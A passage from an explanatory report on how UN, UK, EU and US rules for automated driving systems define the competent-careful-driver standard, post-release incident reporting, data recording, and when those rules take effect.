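In May 2026, the UK proposed that the guidance name two ways to apply the standard of a competent and careful driver. With a reference-driver approach, the manufacturer compares the ADS with a model of a human or with data on human drivers. With a behaviour-based approach, it shows that the ADS behaves as a competent and careful driver should. Under a later proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers may combine approaches, and none is presumed better. They should explain their choice, allow for national differences and select any data on human drivers appropriately.

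This flexibility makes sense because each approach suits different claims. A reference driver can show how quickly the car should respond to a child, and a behavioural rule can cover a fire hose across the road. But manufacturers could pick whichever comparison favours their car. If the reference driver starts at the same speed as the ADS, as in Waymo's NIEON study, the comparison can't show that the car approached the van too fast. An authority reviewing the safety case would have to notice this and ask for evidence about the approach speed.

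The guidance explains the rules without adding obligations, and it was not yet final in November 2026. The responsible working party submitted a version dated 13 November for the World Forum's session of 16 to 20 November. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for its possible adoption.

### After release

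Manufacturers have to report critical events promptly, follow up within 30 days where required and submit data on safety performance every year. Mondaq lists collisions, emergency manoeuvres and driving outside the ODD among the reportable events. Passing a van at 50 km/h without incident involves none of these, so the manufacturer would notice the problem only if it had chosen approach speed as an indicator.

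Each vehicle must also record safety-relevant data. An amendment proposed in May 2026 specifies images from 7 seconds before an event to 7 seconds after it, according to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs. A car at 50 km/h covers about 97 metres in 7 seconds, so the recording would show its whole approach to the crossing. Investigators could then judge whether the car should have slowed down, as well as how quickly it braked.

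The European Commission has tested indicators that might reveal danger before a crash, using an American dataset of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.883 means that a randomly chosen crash looks more dangerous than a randomly chosen piece of normal driving about 88% of the time. This helps rank events, but normal driving is so much more common than crashes that most alarms could still be false. Neither measure would flag a car that passes the van too fast on an empty road.

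The rules also assume that the ADS doesn't learn in the vehicle in a way that changes how it drives, so the car on the road matches the one in the safety case until the manufacturer updates it. The manufacturer can still collect recordings from the fleet, retrain the network at its own premises and send the new version to the cars. The safety case then has to cover that version, including the manoeuvres the developers did not intend to change.

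Japan thinks the rules may need to cover end-to-end systems more fully. In October 2026, it raised concerns that investigators can see little of how such a system makes decisions, may be unable to reproduce its behaviour and may struggle to find the cause of an accident. It proposed to identify the issues, discuss whether these systems need their own requirements and then consider amendments. The rules do not yet contain an agreed answer to Koopman's objection.

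### When and where the rules apply

UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported that the rules were expected to enter into force about a month after adoption. But the formal notice for Regulation No. 185 (United Nations, 2026) gives members of the 1958 agreement six months from 30 July 2026 to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object. Individual members can still decline to apply it. The GTR became an established UN text without such a period, but it binds no manufacturer until a country adopts it.

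The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*, last consolidated in March 2026. Lawyers expect the EU to add Regulation No. 185 to its approval system. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 already sets nearly the same standard as the UN.

The United States has no federal safety standard specifically for ADS. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that members of the 1998 agreement are expected to start incorporating a GTR into their national systems or tell the UN why they can't. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy this GTR into its regulations. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against standards that federal law requires to be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither in the usual sense.

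NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026. Possible topics include safety cases, behavioural competencies and interactions with emergency responders. It has also asked to renew its incident reporting requirements for three years, in a streamlined form that it says will focus on safety-critical information. A company that operates only in the United States can therefore still decide for itself whether to publish a safety case for its learned driver, and what that case has to prove.
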